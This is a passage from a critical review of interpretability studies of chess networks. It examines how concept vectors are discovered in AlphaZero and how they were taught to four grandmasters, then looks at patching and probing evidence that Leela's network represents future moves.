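Here *T* is the length of the line and ‖**v**‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Keeping this sum small favours vectors that use only a few activations. Each inequality compares two positions after the same number of moves and requires the one from the preferred line to score at least as high. If a concept matters only to the side choosing the plan, the researchers use every second position. The problem is convex, so a solver can't get stuck on a solution that is only locally best.

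Taken literally, the formula has a useless answer. The zero vector gives every position a score of 0, which satisfies all the inequalities at the lowest possible cost. A working version needs some extra condition, for example that the preferred line must win each comparison by at least 1 once the lines have parted. With that margin, the method is easy to follow in a made-up layer with only two activations:

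| Moves into the line | Preferred line | Inferior line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 2) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| 2 | (4, 1) | (2, 2) | (2, −1) |

For a vector **v** = (*a*, *b*), the two conditions are 2*a* + *b* ≥ 1 and 2*a* − *b* ≥ 1. Adding them gives 4*a* ≥ 2, so *a* must be at least 0.5, and so must |*a*| + |*b*|, the sum the solver minimizes. The vector (0.5, 0) meets both conditions and reaches this minimum. It scores the preferred line 1.5 and the inferior line 0.5 after one move, and 2 and 1 after two. The vector (0.6, 0.2) also meets both conditions, but its sum is 0.8. A vector that uses only the second activation can't meet both, because the preferred line has the higher value on that activation after one move and the lower value after two. The solver therefore returns (0.5, 0), which uses only the first activation. If that activation measured White's space, an inspector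 would conclude that White was playing for space.

When AlphaZero is avoiding something, the team reverses the inequalities. In the example, this gives (−0.5, 0), the same direction with the opposite sign. The calculation therefore doesn't show whether AlphaZero was playing for more of one thing or less of its opposite, and someone has to work that out from the positions.

A real layer has 16,384 activations, but a single position provides few conditions. For a line of ten moves, the formula gives five inferior lines and so at most 50 comparisons. With so many more weights than conditions, some vector will nearly always fit, whether or not AlphaZero's choice depends on a single idea. Fitting one position is therefore almost no evidence of such an idea, and the evidence has to come from other positions.

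Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, show how easily a comparison of two lines can pick up an irrelevant difference. They also compare what follows a better move with what follows a worse one, using Stockfish's lines, but they don't look inside a network. A language model writes a small program to describe the difference, which returns true or false for a position. One program checked whether Black had a pawn on d6, which separated the two sets of positions but had little to do with why one side was better. They caught this error with positions that follow the good line for several moves until the stronger side makes a weaker move and loses its advantage. The pawn is still on d6 in these positions, so the program gives the wrong answer.

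They score each explanation by its accuracy on new positions from the good line, the bad line and these near misses, and take the lowest of the three. Over 100 test positions, eight language models averaged between 0.031 and 0.173 when asked directly. When the models first built a collection of reusable motifs and the explanations came from it, the best average was 0.296. Finding a difference between two lines is evidently much easier than finding one that matters. The inferior lines that branch off late in the AlphaZero study resemble these near misses, but Schut and colleagues use them to fit the vector, so testing the vector would require new ones.

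Fitting one vector to many positions would make a chance fit less likely, but a single direction may not exist. In *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, Poupart (2024) applied the idea to Leela, using a method that rewrites activations as combinations of learned features. A linear classifier then used those features to predict whether a position came from a preferred or an inferior line. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its positive answers that were right with the share of actual positives it found, was 0.578. Random guessing would score about 0.5 if both kinds of position were equally common. A score this close to chance would be expected if the network prefers lines for different reasons in different positions. It could also mean that the features were poor, and Poupart does report unwanted ones.

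The activations come from showing the network each later position in turn, after the search has found it. Even a vector that fits them therefore describes only what the network represents when it sees those positions. The network may not represent the plan when it sees only the first position.

### Checking the method on known concepts

To find out whether the optimisation recovers real concepts, Schut and colleagues first applied it to concepts that people already know. For a concept visible in a single position, **v** only has to give a score of zero or more to each position known to contain it. The team then tested the vectors on positions not used in the fitting. According to the journal version, the vectors are high-quality and the method needs little data to find them.

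A vector that does well on new positions may still have no influence on the network's moves, as is true of an accurate probe. To test for influence, the team strengthened vectors inside the network for themes from the Strategic Test Suite, a public collection of chess problems sorted by strategic idea, and looked at the effect on its play.

The experiment covers only known themes. The claim that the newly discovered vectors drive play relies on the team having built them from lines that AlphaZero preferred, but this method would also pick out a feature that merely accompanies good lines. The same experiment could be run in reverse on a discovered vector. If weakening it in the position above made the network much less likely to move its queen to c1, while weakening other vectors of the same size did not, an auditor would have reason to believe that the vector contributes to the choice.

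The known concepts also gave the method an advantage it lacks in real use, because someone had already sorted the positions by theme. A discovered vector starts from one position and a preference, and there is no known answer to check it against.

### Comparing the rank of human and AlphaZero games

To decide which layers to search, the team reasoned that new concepts are most likely to be in layers where AlphaZero's games contain more information than human games do. They measured this with matrix rank, which is the number of independent directions a matrix's rows cover. They ran positions from grandmaster games and from AlphaZero's games through AlphaZero's network, then stacked the activations in one matrix for each set of games, with one row per position. They used 17,184 positions, more than the number of activations in any layer, so that the number of positions would not limit the rank.

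| Layer | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| 19, the last of the main network | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| 23, in the policy head | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

At layer 19 the rank is 412 higher (about 5%) for AlphaZero's games, and at layer 23 it is 227 higher (about 3.5%). Layer 20 can't show a difference because both sets of games reach the maximum rank. Schut and colleagues chose layers 19 and 23 for their search and treat the higher ranks as evidence that AlphaZero has knowledge that humans lack.

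A rank difference of 412 guarantees that at least 412 independent directions in AlphaZero's sample lie outside the space covered by the human sample. These may not represent 412 new concepts, because one concept can occupy several directions, and a direction counts fully even if the activations hardly vary along it. The rank also depends on the threshold below which researchers choose to treat variation as rounding error.

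AlphaZero's games might simply contain a wider variety of positions, partly because they are longer. The journal version answers this objection by noting that the rank at the input is slightly lower for AlphaZero's games. This answer is weaker than it seems, because two sets of positions can have the same rank at the input but contain different combinations of features. Suppose the input has two yes-or-no features, and a deeper layer keeps both and adds a unit that is 1 only when both are present. If the human games contain one position with only the first feature and another with only the second, the deeper layer gives (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). AlphaZero's games contain these and also a position with both features, which gives (1, 1, 1). The input has rank 2 in both cases, but the added position, which only combines two familiar features, raises the deeper layer's rank from 2 for the human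 games to 3 for AlphaZero's.

Grandmasters may have something to learn from AlphaZero about a combination they avoid, but they may also understand it well and have reasons not to play it. The rank comparison is best seen as a sensible way to choose a layer.

### Filtering by teaching a weaker network

The optimisation produces many vectors. Schut and colleagues expected some, possibly many, of them to represent known concepts or apply to only one position. Their first filter keeps a concept only if another network can learn it from examples.

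For each vector, the researchers look for prototypes, which are other positions where the preferred line scores at least as high on that vector as an inferior line at every step. They randomly split the prototypes into a training set and a test set. The student is an earlier version of AlphaZero that can play some chess but supposedly hasn't learned this concept. To choose it, they count how often each earlier version picks the same best move as the final network on the test prototypes, and take the latest version that agrees less than 20% of the time. They then train the student to match the final network's move probabilities on the training prototypes, and count again how often the two agree on the test prototypes.

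Any lesson from a stronger player might help, so the team also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The students trained on prototypes improved more. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they matched the final network as often as versions of AlphaZero trained for 10,000 to 250,000 iterations of self-play. In the 2023 version of the paper, the upper figure was 100,000.

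The students trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which suggests that they learned something beyond the specific concept. The prototypes may just be unusually instructive. One could test this by teaching students from positions selected with an arbitrary vector. The journal version states that a random vector would bring no improvement, but the control in its main text uses random positions, not positions selected with a random vector.

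Such a control matters because an arbitrary vector would also yield prototypes. If each of ten steps had an independent 50% chance of favouring the preferred line, about one position in 1,000 would qualify by luck, or roughly 100 in a collection of 100,000. The real number would be higher because consecutive positions are similar, so a vector that favours the preferred line at one step is likely to favour it at the next. Evidence that the positions share anything beyond meeting this numerical criterion has to come from the student's improvement on new prototypes.

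The vector is used only to select positions. The student receives those positions and the final network's move probabilities, but never the vector itself. Successful teaching shows that the positions have something learnable in common, which might be the concept the vector represents or something that tends to occur with it.

The student is also not a good stand-in for a human expert. The version in the published results had completed 16,000 training iterations. Kramnik, working with McGrath and colleagues, saw only a crude grasp of material at that stage. Such a network lacks much of what any club player knows, so a concept that is new to the student can already be familiar to a grandmaster.

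This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. Schut and colleagues attribute the high rate to their rule for choosing a student, which must agree with the final network less than 20% of the time. They don't explain how that rule eliminates a concept. Perhaps they dropped concepts that all the available students already handled too well. In that case, most of the rejected vectors would represent concepts a weak network has already learned, rather than concepts too advanced to teach.

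### Scoring novelty against human games

The second filter asks whether a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human games. The team applies singular value decomposition to the two matrices of activations. This produces a list of perpendicular directions for each matrix, ordered by how much of the activations' size they account for. The team then tries to rebuild the concept vector from the first *k* directions of each list:

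novelty = min ‖**v** − Σᵢ βᵢ**h**ᵢ‖² − min ‖**v** − Σᵢ γᵢ**a**ᵢ‖²

The **h**ᵢ are the directions from human games, the **a**ᵢ are those from AlphaZero's games, and regression finds the best coefficients βᵢ and γᵢ. (The printed formula takes the directions from the wrong factor of the decomposition. Vectors in that factor have one entry per position, but a concept vector has one entry per activation, like the vectors in the other factor.) A positive score means AlphaZero's directions rebuild the concept more accurately than the human ones do. The team accepts a concept only if the score is positive for every *k* they try.

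For the toy vector (0.5, 0), suppose the leading direction is (0.6, 0.8) in human games and (0.8, 0.6) in AlphaZero's. With *k* = 1, the human direction leaves a squared error of 0.25 − 0.3² = 0.16 and AlphaZero's leaves 0.25 − 0.4² = 0.09, so the novelty is 0.07. The concept counts as novel because it lies closer to AlphaZero's leading direction than to the human one, even though the first activation clearly varies in human games too. An idea that humans know but seldom use could count as novel for the same reason.

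The novelty filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter, so nearly three quarters of them counted as novel. This share is hard to interpret without knowing how many familiar concepts would also pass. The vectors come from positions in AlphaZero's games, and that alone could make them easier to rebuild from directions found in those games. Scoring vectors for familiar concepts such as the bishop pair or king safety in the same way, or extracting vectors from human games by the same method, would show how large this advantage is.

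A sample of human games is also an incomplete record of what humans know. Grandmasters analyse far more lines than they play, and reject some as too risky or too hard to handle under time pressure. The date of the games matters too. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), novel ideas from game-playing programs have changed how expert communities approach Go and chess. An idea could be absent from older games but routine in recent ones because players have since learned it from an engine.

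In the journal version, Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a discovered concept may be closely related to known ones, such as sacrificing material or creating a long-term weakness, but argue that it can still be new in how it applies to particular arrangements of pieces. They add that any description in words will sound like existing ideas, and that their method doesn't produce descriptions anyway. To avoid these arguments, they use a numerical measure to answer a narrower question, whether the concept is more prominent in one collection of games than in another.

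The researchers tried to relate the discoveries to known concepts by drawing a graph in which the weight of a link depends on how strongly two concepts are related and how often they occur together. One discovered concept was linked to White's space and to recapturing pieces. If this concept is new, it is probably a new use of old ideas. That would make it easier for a strong player to learn, but also harder to prove that players didn't already know it.

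### Concepts the method cannot find

The search considers only linear concepts. Suppose a layer has two activations, one for each king, equal to 1 if the king has castled kingside and −1 if it has castled queenside. Players know that attacks often become sharper when the kings have castled on opposite sides, which corresponds to (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Any weighted sum of the two activations that is positive for one of these is negative for the other, so no vector in this layer can represent the idea. The network could still compute it in a later layer, where a vector might represent it.

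Preferring vectors with few nonzero weights can also exclude ideas that occur all over the board. McGrath and colleagues suspected this of their probes for pawn concepts. A sparse vector fitted to a single position is likely to favour features that identify the idea on the squares where it occurred, so it may miss the same idea on the other side of the board. The method also assigns one concept to each plan, although Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a plan may involve several. As *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* points out, Schut and colleagues analysed only standard chess positions, so it is unknown whether the vectors would represent the same concepts in the unusual starting positions of Chess960.

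For an audit, the filters are a larger problem than any of these restrictions. Together they let through about 1.7% of the candidates, but the main text doesn't give the number of candidates, so readers can't use it to calculate how many concepts remained. The remaining concepts are all teachable because the team removed everything that failed the teaching test. They can show that some of what AlphaZero represents is teachable, but not how much.

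This was a reasonable choice for a team that wanted material for grandmasters. An auditor would be at least as interested in the rejected vectors. Some were probably accidents of a single position and others basic chess, but a few may have represented ideas that AlphaZero uses and that no student could learn from examples. The 97.6% figure counts all three kinds together. The team also measured novelty only after the teaching test, so it is unclear whether the rejected concepts were more or less familiar to humans than the ones that passed. To learn more, an auditor could first score every candidate for novelty, then amplify the novel ones to see which affect play, and then count how many of those a student fails to learn.

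## Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tested the concepts that passed both filters on four of the world's strongest players. In *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* (2024), the Lichess blogger jk_182 identifies them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. All four have held a world title of some kind, though Gukesh became world champion only after the experiment. Kramnik had worked with DeepMind on AlphaZero before, so he already knew the program's style well. The published scores are anonymous, so outsiders can't tell whether that helped him.

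### Three rounds of puzzles

In the first phase, each grandmaster received a set of positions, chose a move in each and wrote down their reasoning. In the second, they went through the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred line and a few alternatives. In the third, they solved new positions that belonged to the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned positions to the first and third phases.

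The team taught the concepts by example, as coaches do when they set puzzles on a theme. It gave no explanations in words, partly because these could have introduced errors of their own. The team also didn't tell the players which puzzles shared a theme. Each player worked on three or four concepts at once, with four puzzles per concept in each set and limited time, and had to notice what any of the puzzles had in common. Each player got a different set of concepts because the team wanted to try as many as possible, and it tried 13 in all.

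A puzzle counted as solved if the player found AlphaZero's move, but according to the 2023 version by Schut and colleagues, the right move with the wrong reasoning counted as a failure.

### The scores and their uncertainty

The 2023 version gave only percentages. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the journal version, gives the number of puzzles each player solved:

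| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching | Percentages in the 2023 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 0% to 42% |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 33% to 58% |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 25% to 42% |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 38% to 44% |
| All (added up here) | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | – |

All four grandmasters improved, and the group's success rate rose from 25% to 47%. One player's result is listed as seven out of 15, or 44%, but seven out of 15 is 47%. The journal version still lists this player's gain as 6 percentage points, which fits seven out of 16. Either a puzzle was dropped between the two versions or one of the numbers is a misprint.

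That one-puzzle discrepancy matters because there were only four players. By the printed counts, the four players gained 42, 25, 17 and 9 percentage points, an average of 23. If each player counts as one observation, the 95% confidence interval for the average gain, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, runs from 1 to 45 points. If grandmaster 4 had 16 puzzles in the last set, the interval runs from −1 to 46 and so includes no improvement. Treating all 103 answers as independent gives a narrower interval, from 4 to 40 points, but answers from the same player or about the same concept are probably not independent.

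The journal version also breaks the results down by concept. Players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, which matches the table (11 more puzzles solved across 13 concepts). The paper reports a standard error of 0.12 for this average and calls the improvement statistically significant.

The standard error looks too small. Two concepts fell by at least one puzzle each, so the eight that rose must have gained at least 13 puzzles in total to leave a net gain of 11. The standard error is smallest if those 13 puzzles are spread as evenly as possible, with five concepts gaining two and three gaining one. It is then 0.32, nearly three times the printed value. A standard error of 0.32 gives a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles out of four, so the improvement would still be significant by the usual standard, but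 not by much.

Schut and colleagues say the result should count only as a proof of concept and that statistical conclusions need a larger study.

### Other reasons for a higher score

Suppose the improvement is real. The players may still have learned something other than the concepts.

By the third phase, the grandmasters had seen AlphaZero's answers to 12 or 16 puzzles, many of them quiet or strange-looking moves. That alone could teach a strong player to distrust the natural move and look for a stranger one. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which they call priming, but argue that top players look for non-obvious ideas anyway and are harder to prime than weaker ones. This is reasonable for chess in general, but even a world champion doesn't know in advance what kind of move will be correct in a particular set of puzzles. Grandmaster 1, who solved none of the first 12 puzzles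 and five of the next 12, accounts for almost half of the group's net gain. This player may have learned three new concepts or may have worked out what the researchers were looking for.

A control group would help tell these apart. Its members would study AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions in the second phase and then solve the same final puzzles. If they improved just as much, the concepts would have contributed nothing. The team used such a control when teaching weaker versions of AlphaZero, but not with the grandmasters, whose time was scarce.

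The final puzzles may also have been easier. Suppose a concept has eight puzzles, four easy and four hard, and four are chosen at random for the final set. In 17 of the 70 possible divisions, or about 24%, the final set contains at least three of the easy ones. Chance is just as likely to make the final set harder, so this adds noise but doesn't bias the results towards improvement, and the intervals above already allow for it to some extent. But it makes results for single concepts almost uninformative. Giving half the players the two sets in reverse order would balance out the difficulty, but only if several players studied the same concept, which didn't happen in this study.

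The scoring counted only AlphaZero's move as correct, so a player who found a different move of equal strength would have received no credit. Schut and colleagues report that some grandmasters mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but played another. Their answers counted the same as those of a player who never considered the move. A strong engine could instead measure how much weaker each chosen move is than the best one, so that an equally good move would get full credit even if AlphaZero preferred another.

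Other researchers could fill some of these gaps. AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary, and the team withholds the players' individual answers for privacy, but the puzzles are public. Researchers without access to AlphaZero could give them to a new group of grandmasters and include a proper control. Research on this kind of teaching still seems scarce. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) call human learning "understudied" in the title of their paper, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*.

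### A concept that one grandmaster seemed to learn

The journal version describes two puzzles for a concept on which one player went from none out of four to two out of four.

In the first, White has to choose a square for a bishop. The grandmaster put it on e3, following the textbook advice to bring out the pieces and control the centre. AlphaZero puts it on g5, where Black can chase it away by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, where the grandmaster had put it. Each side has made one extra move, and the only difference on the board is that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

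That pawn helps to shelter Black's king. In the line AlphaZero calculated, Black castles, the two sides exchange knights, and White's queen captures a pawn in the centre. Black then moves a knight, which opens a bishop's attack on the queen. White ignores the threat and takes the knight, Black takes the queen, and White takes the bishop. By the usual count, White has given up a queen worth nine points for a bishop, a knight and a pawn worth seven. White still stands better because Black's pawn on h6 leaves the king exposed, but the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

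The second puzzle comes from a different game. AlphaZero moves White's queen to d2, where it attacks nothing. The grandmaster missed this move in the first phase but later, with AlphaZero's line available, explained that the queen stops a black knight from coming to e4 and protects a pawn on f4. The more surprising part of the plan comes five moves later, when White pushes the pawn in front of its own king two squares and lets Black's queen capture it with check. The grandmaster called this push "not natural". Players learn early to avoid such moves because they lose a pawn and open lines towards the king. Here the king steps into the corner, and the opened position suits White's pieces better than Black's.

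According to the researchers, both plans begin with a quiet move that improves White's position and prepares an unusual sacrifice. They warn that this description may not capture the whole concept and admit that the common element isn't immediately clear. Readers who discussed *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* on Lichess had the same trouble. One, CheckRaiseMate, looked at both positions and the related human concepts and still couldn't say what the concept was or how to use it to play better.

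Solving two puzzles out of four is weak evidence that the grandmaster had understood the concept. A player with a 25% success rate, the group's average before teaching, would solve at least two out of four about 26% of the time without learning anything. With 13 concepts in the study, a few should show a rise like this by luck.

Schut and colleagues linked the concept behind these two puzzles to recapturing and to White's space, the room White's pieces have behind their own pawns. In their graph, the link from the concept to space is positive, which they interpret to mean that the plan gains space. The link from space to the concept is negative, which they take to mean that the plan occurs more often when White has little space to begin with. Links with recapturing are positive in both directions, which they explain by supposing that White wins material back later.

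These readings fit the second puzzle, where the pawn push gains space, better than the first. They are also easy to produce after the fact. If space had a positive link to the concept, someone could have argued that the plan needs plenty of space to work. A better test would be to derive a prediction from the graph, such as that White's space usually increases within ten moves, and count how often this happens in new positions for the concept compared with other AlphaZero positions.

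### A concept that a grandmaster did not learn

The 2023 version by Schut and colleagues also discusses a concept that teaching failed to get across, in which AlphaZero gives up material for space. The idea is old, and in many openings a player offers a pawn for freer play, but it is hard to know when the trade is worth it.

A material advantage, such as an extra pawn, is easy to count and usually lasts, but a space advantage matters only while the opponent's pieces need the room. Suppose White gives up a pawn to shut in a black rook and bishop behind their own pawns. If Black can't free them, White is in effect playing with two extra pieces. If Black can exchange them for active white pieces, the advantage disappears and White is a pawn down. The two cases can look nearly identical when White gives up the pawn, and which one it is may depend on a move much later in the game.

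Four examples of successful sacrifices do little to teach a player when to sacrifice, because none shows a similar position in which AlphaZero would decline the trade. A player could conclude that AlphaZero favors space, which is true but doesn't help them decide whether to sacrifice in the next position. Near misses, in which the same sacrifice visibly fails, would probably teach more. This works well in the bishop puzzle, where a player can compare the same line with the pawn on h6 and on h7.

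The concept may also have been teachable, but this player had a bad set of puzzles. The experiment can't distinguish a concept humans can't learn from one that needed twenty examples instead of four.

### New ideas or better judgement

Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero and human players differ mainly in how they connect ideas to positions. A trained player who sees a type of position thinks first of the plans that usually go with it. AlphaZero formed its own connections through self-play, puts less emphasis on material and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. They add that AlphaZero learned to play the best move, whereas people play human opponents and may choose a move because the opponent is tired or short of time. They present all this as conjecture.

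In *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, jk_182 offers a simpler explanation. Players often know an idea and see that they could use it, but reject it because they miss a strong move while calculating. Weighing several good ideas against each other can also be harder than finding them. On this view, the grandmasters missed some moves because AlphaZero calculates better than they do.

The bishop puzzle supports jk_182's view. Provoking a pawn move near the enemy king is a standard idea, as the researchers say, and every grandmaster knows it. It is strong here because of a particular sequence ending in a queen sacrifice, which works only with the pawn on one of two adjacent squares. Someone who calculated that sequence would choose the right move without any new concept. The move also has a more ordinary justification. According to jk_182, Black gets a good position against the grandmaster's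 choice by preparing to advance a pawn to f5, and that plan is weaker once the other pawn is on h6.

Still, nobody can calculate every line, and players rely on concepts to decide which ones to calculate. A grandmaster who had learned to take quiet provocations more seriously would calculate the bishop move instead of dismissing it. The players' written comments could help show whether teaching improved their ideas or only their calculation or judgement. If it improved their ideas, AlphaZero's move should appear more often among the moves they considered. If it improved only their calculation or judgement, they should consider the move about as often as before but choose it more. The team has the comments and could publish averages over the four players, which would reveal little about any one of them.

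If AlphaZero mostly applies familiar ideas at unfamiliar times, an auditor already knows the ideas and needs to learn when it applies them. If the difference is mostly calculation, no set of concepts will close the gap, and the auditor needs an engine to check the lines.

### Agreeing with the machine and checking it

The experiment measured how often the grandmasters agreed with AlphaZero, much as the earlier test had done for a weaker network. It didn't measure anyone's play, although the LessWrong post *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero* summarises the study as showing that grandmasters can improve their own play by observing AlphaZero.

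Copying a stronger player's moves is easier than learning the reasons for them. In the first puzzle, one student might move the bishop to g5 just because AlphaZero seems to like provoking pawns, while another might make the same move and explain that it weakens the king enough for the queen sacrifice to work. Because of the rule about wrong reasoning, the scores partly reflect the ability to explain a move, but they don't show how often a player found the right move and failed to explain it correctly.

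An auditor needs to recognise when the machine's move is bad. That requires knowing the conditions the move needs to work and being able to check whether the position meets them. A player who understands the bishop move should object if AlphaZero offers the queen with the pawn still on h7. The experiment did not test this, and under its marking scheme a grandmaster who correctly rejected a mistake by AlphaZero would have lost the point.

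In the 2023 version of the paper by Schut and colleagues, a grandmaster disputed AlphaZero's choice of a pawn move to g4, which leads to a draw. Under the marking rules, this disagreement can only count against the grandmaster. An auditor would check the move with a much longer search and, if the grandmaster was right, look for similar positions where AlphaZero goes wrong.

The same puzzles could be used to test whether grandmasters can spot AlphaZero's mistakes. Researchers could collect 20 of AlphaZero's choices, ten sound and ten that a far deeper search has shown to be mistakes, and ask grandmasters to sort them before and after the lessons. A player who had learned only to trust AlphaZero would approve all 20, getting ten right but catching no mistakes. That player might still do very well in the original experiment. Lessons that consist entirely of AlphaZero's good moves could even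 make players worse at checking, by teaching them to accept strange moves when unsure.

Schut and colleagues propose letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies, instead of only reading its preferred lines. The grandmaster who put the bishop on e3 could then play on from there and find out what was wrong with the move, or discover that AlphaZero had no good reply.

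## Evidence that Leela's network looks ahead

The plans that the grandmasters studied came from AlphaZero's search. Leela's network, used without search, makes a single pass through its 15 layers, yet it often finds a move whose purpose becomes clear only after the opponent replies. It may have learned to recognize such positions, or it may work out future moves within those layers. Jenner and colleagues tested the second possibility.

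One puzzle serves as an example in all the experiments. Black's king is in the corner on h8, behind a pawn on h7. White moves a knight to g6, giving check, and Black's only reply is to take it with the h-pawn. That opens the h-file, and White's rook moves from d4 to h4 to give mate. White gives up the knight on the first move because of the rook move on the third, counting Black's reply as the second. If the network looks ahead here, it should internally represent the rook's arrival on h4, and its choice of the knight move should depend on that representation.

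### How 900,000 puzzles became 22,500

The team started with 900,000 puzzles that Lichess had generated by computer analysis of human games. In each puzzle, only one move keeps the advantage, and each comes with its principal variation, the best line for both sides. Early results on ordinary puzzles were noisy, and the effects were often small. In a LessWrong post about the project, Jenner and colleagues suggest that many of these puzzles were easy enough to solve by recognising a pattern.

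They therefore filtered the puzzles using a much weaker network, Little Demon 2, which has 390,000 parameters compared with Leela's 109 million. They kept only puzzles in which the weak network assigned a probability of at most 10% to each move the solver has to find, and Leela assigned at least 50% to each. The weak network also had to assign at least 50% to the opponent's reply, because if there were several good replies, each could lead to a different third move, and there would be no single third move to look for.

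About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5% of the original set, passed the filter. The team chose the cut-offs by looking at a few puzzles and judging whether they seemed interesting, and did not adjust them to improve the results. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% in the original set. This is usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece, as on g6. The effects are generally much weaker in the other 17%, so the averages mainly describe sacrifices.

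### Choosing a change that spoils the solution

To make the spoiled positions that activation patching requires, the team generated a few hundred candidates per puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving some other piece to an empty square. They kept a candidate only if it cut Leela's probability for the original move to below 10% without lowering the weak network's log odds for that move by more than 0.2, which would take a move from 10% to about 8%. They also rejected changes that clearly improved the position for the player to move, since these often just make another move better. Of the remaining candidates, they chose the one that changed the weak network's move probabilities least.

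In the knight puzzle, the change is on h6, where any piece would stand between the rook on h4 and the king on h8. A player thinking only about the knight check would hardly notice it, but Leela reacts to it, and patching can trace where in the network that reaction occurs.

Leela normally receives the last eight positions of the game as well as the current one, and a convincing altered history is hard to invent. So the team trained the network a little further until it behaved the same without the history. The adjusted network was as strong as the original.

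### The square where the rook will land

The team patched every square at every layer, one at a time. In the knight puzzle, the early layers are most sensitive at h6, the middle layers at h4, and the late layers at g6. The results for h6 and g6 were predictable, because the two positions differ at h6, so the difference has to enter the network there, and the network calculates the knight move's final score partly from the activations of g6, but nothing in the network's design singles out h4.

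The same happens on average over all the puzzles. At layer 10, patching the target square of the third move lowers the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88. For comparison, the team took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares that were neither the changed square nor the target of the first or third move. Choosing the maximum each time raises this figure, but it still averaged only 0.55, which would lower a move's probability from 50% to about 37%.

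This comparison also counts against the explanation that a change on h6 disturbs h4 simply because the two squares are on the same file. The squares h5 and h7 are on that file too, and the comparison would have picked up any large effect there.

The effect varies a good deal between puzzles, though. Jenner told Filan (2024), in *38.3*, an episode of a podcast about AI risk, that some puzzles show no effect at all, even after the filtering. The team examined some of these by hand and often thought the lack of an effect was reasonable, but Jenner granted that these after-the-fact explanations might not convince anyone else.

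Patching the target square of the opponent's reply has no comparable effect, even in puzzles where it differs from the first move's target. Jenner and colleagues guess that this is because the replies in their puzzles are obvious, and because hiding the opponent's best reply wouldn't make the first move look any worse. Patching the squares where pieces start, such as d4 for the rook, also has no comparable effect, and they have no explanation for this.

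### How the information travels between squares

If the information about the rook is on h4 and the network scores the knight move on g6, some part of the network must move that information from h4 to g6. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of the 360 attention heads in turn, and one stood out, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12).

In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of this head's 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights is the one that moves information from the third move's target square to the first move's, here from h4 to g6. Jenner and colleagues describe this as moving information "backward in time". When they set only this weight to zero, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5 in more than 10% of the puzzles, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

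Zeroing just one of about 1.5 million attention weights can have a remarkably large effect. In most puzzles, though, the fall was smaller than 1.5, so the network must often have other ways to reach its choice. L12H12 is also specialised. In puzzles where the opponent's reply goes to a different square from the first move, zeroing the head's 4,095 other weights has a larger effect than zeroing the supposedly crucial one, so the head may have a different function in those positions.

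The heads that follow the moves of one type of piece seem to work in the opposite direction. The team looked at attention weights in random positions and found 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. They suspected that the network uses these heads partly to work out what a piece could do after a future move. In the knight puzzle, the rook heads would pass information from h4 along the file to the king.

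To test this, the team blocked all the information that the relevant piece's attention heads move from the third move's target square, except to the square where that piece starts. The network could still represent the third move but could less easily use those heads to trace what followed from it. For a rook, this meant zeroing 63 weights in each of 29 heads, about 1,800 in all. The log odds of the first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Blocking other pieces' heads or a random square had little effect.

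The team ran this test only on puzzles whose best line continues beyond the third move, so that there would be consequences left to trace. The knight puzzle illustrates the idea but is too short to be included in the test. The intervention is also much broader than cutting one weight, and these heads probably do many simpler things, such as registering what the pieces attack now. The controls make general damage an unlikely explanation, but they don't show that the heads trace the consequences of an imagined move rather than, say, marking h4 as a good square for a rook.

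### Reading the rook's move from the activations

The third experiment trained a probe to name the square where the third move will land. Its design copies the way an attention head compares two squares. Write **h**ᵧ for the 768 activations of square *y* at some layer and **h**₁ for those of the first move's target, which the experimenter reads from Leela's own output. The probe gives each square the score

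*s*(*y*) = (**U** **h**ᵧ) · (**V** **h**₁) + *c*

and turns the 64 scores into probabilities. The matrices **U** and **V** reduce each set of 768 activations to 32 numbers, and training adjusts them and the constant *c*. In the knight puzzle, the probe receives g6 and should give h4 the highest score. A second probe of the same form then looks for the square where the piece starts.

The team trained the probes on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. Accuracy for the target square mostly rises from layer to layer and reaches 92% after layer 12. The same kind of probe gets 15% when trained on a copy of Leela with random parameters. Guessing among the 64 squares would get under 2%, so even a random network passes on some useful information about the board, but the 92% accuracy clearly depends on what Leela learned in training.

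A random network is a weak baseline, however. A probe might do fairly well on any trained network that represents which squares each piece attacks, because good third moves are often checks or captures. Training a probe on a competent network that fails these puzzles would be a harder test. Jenner told Filan that the probing result alone would leave it very unclear what was going on inside the network.

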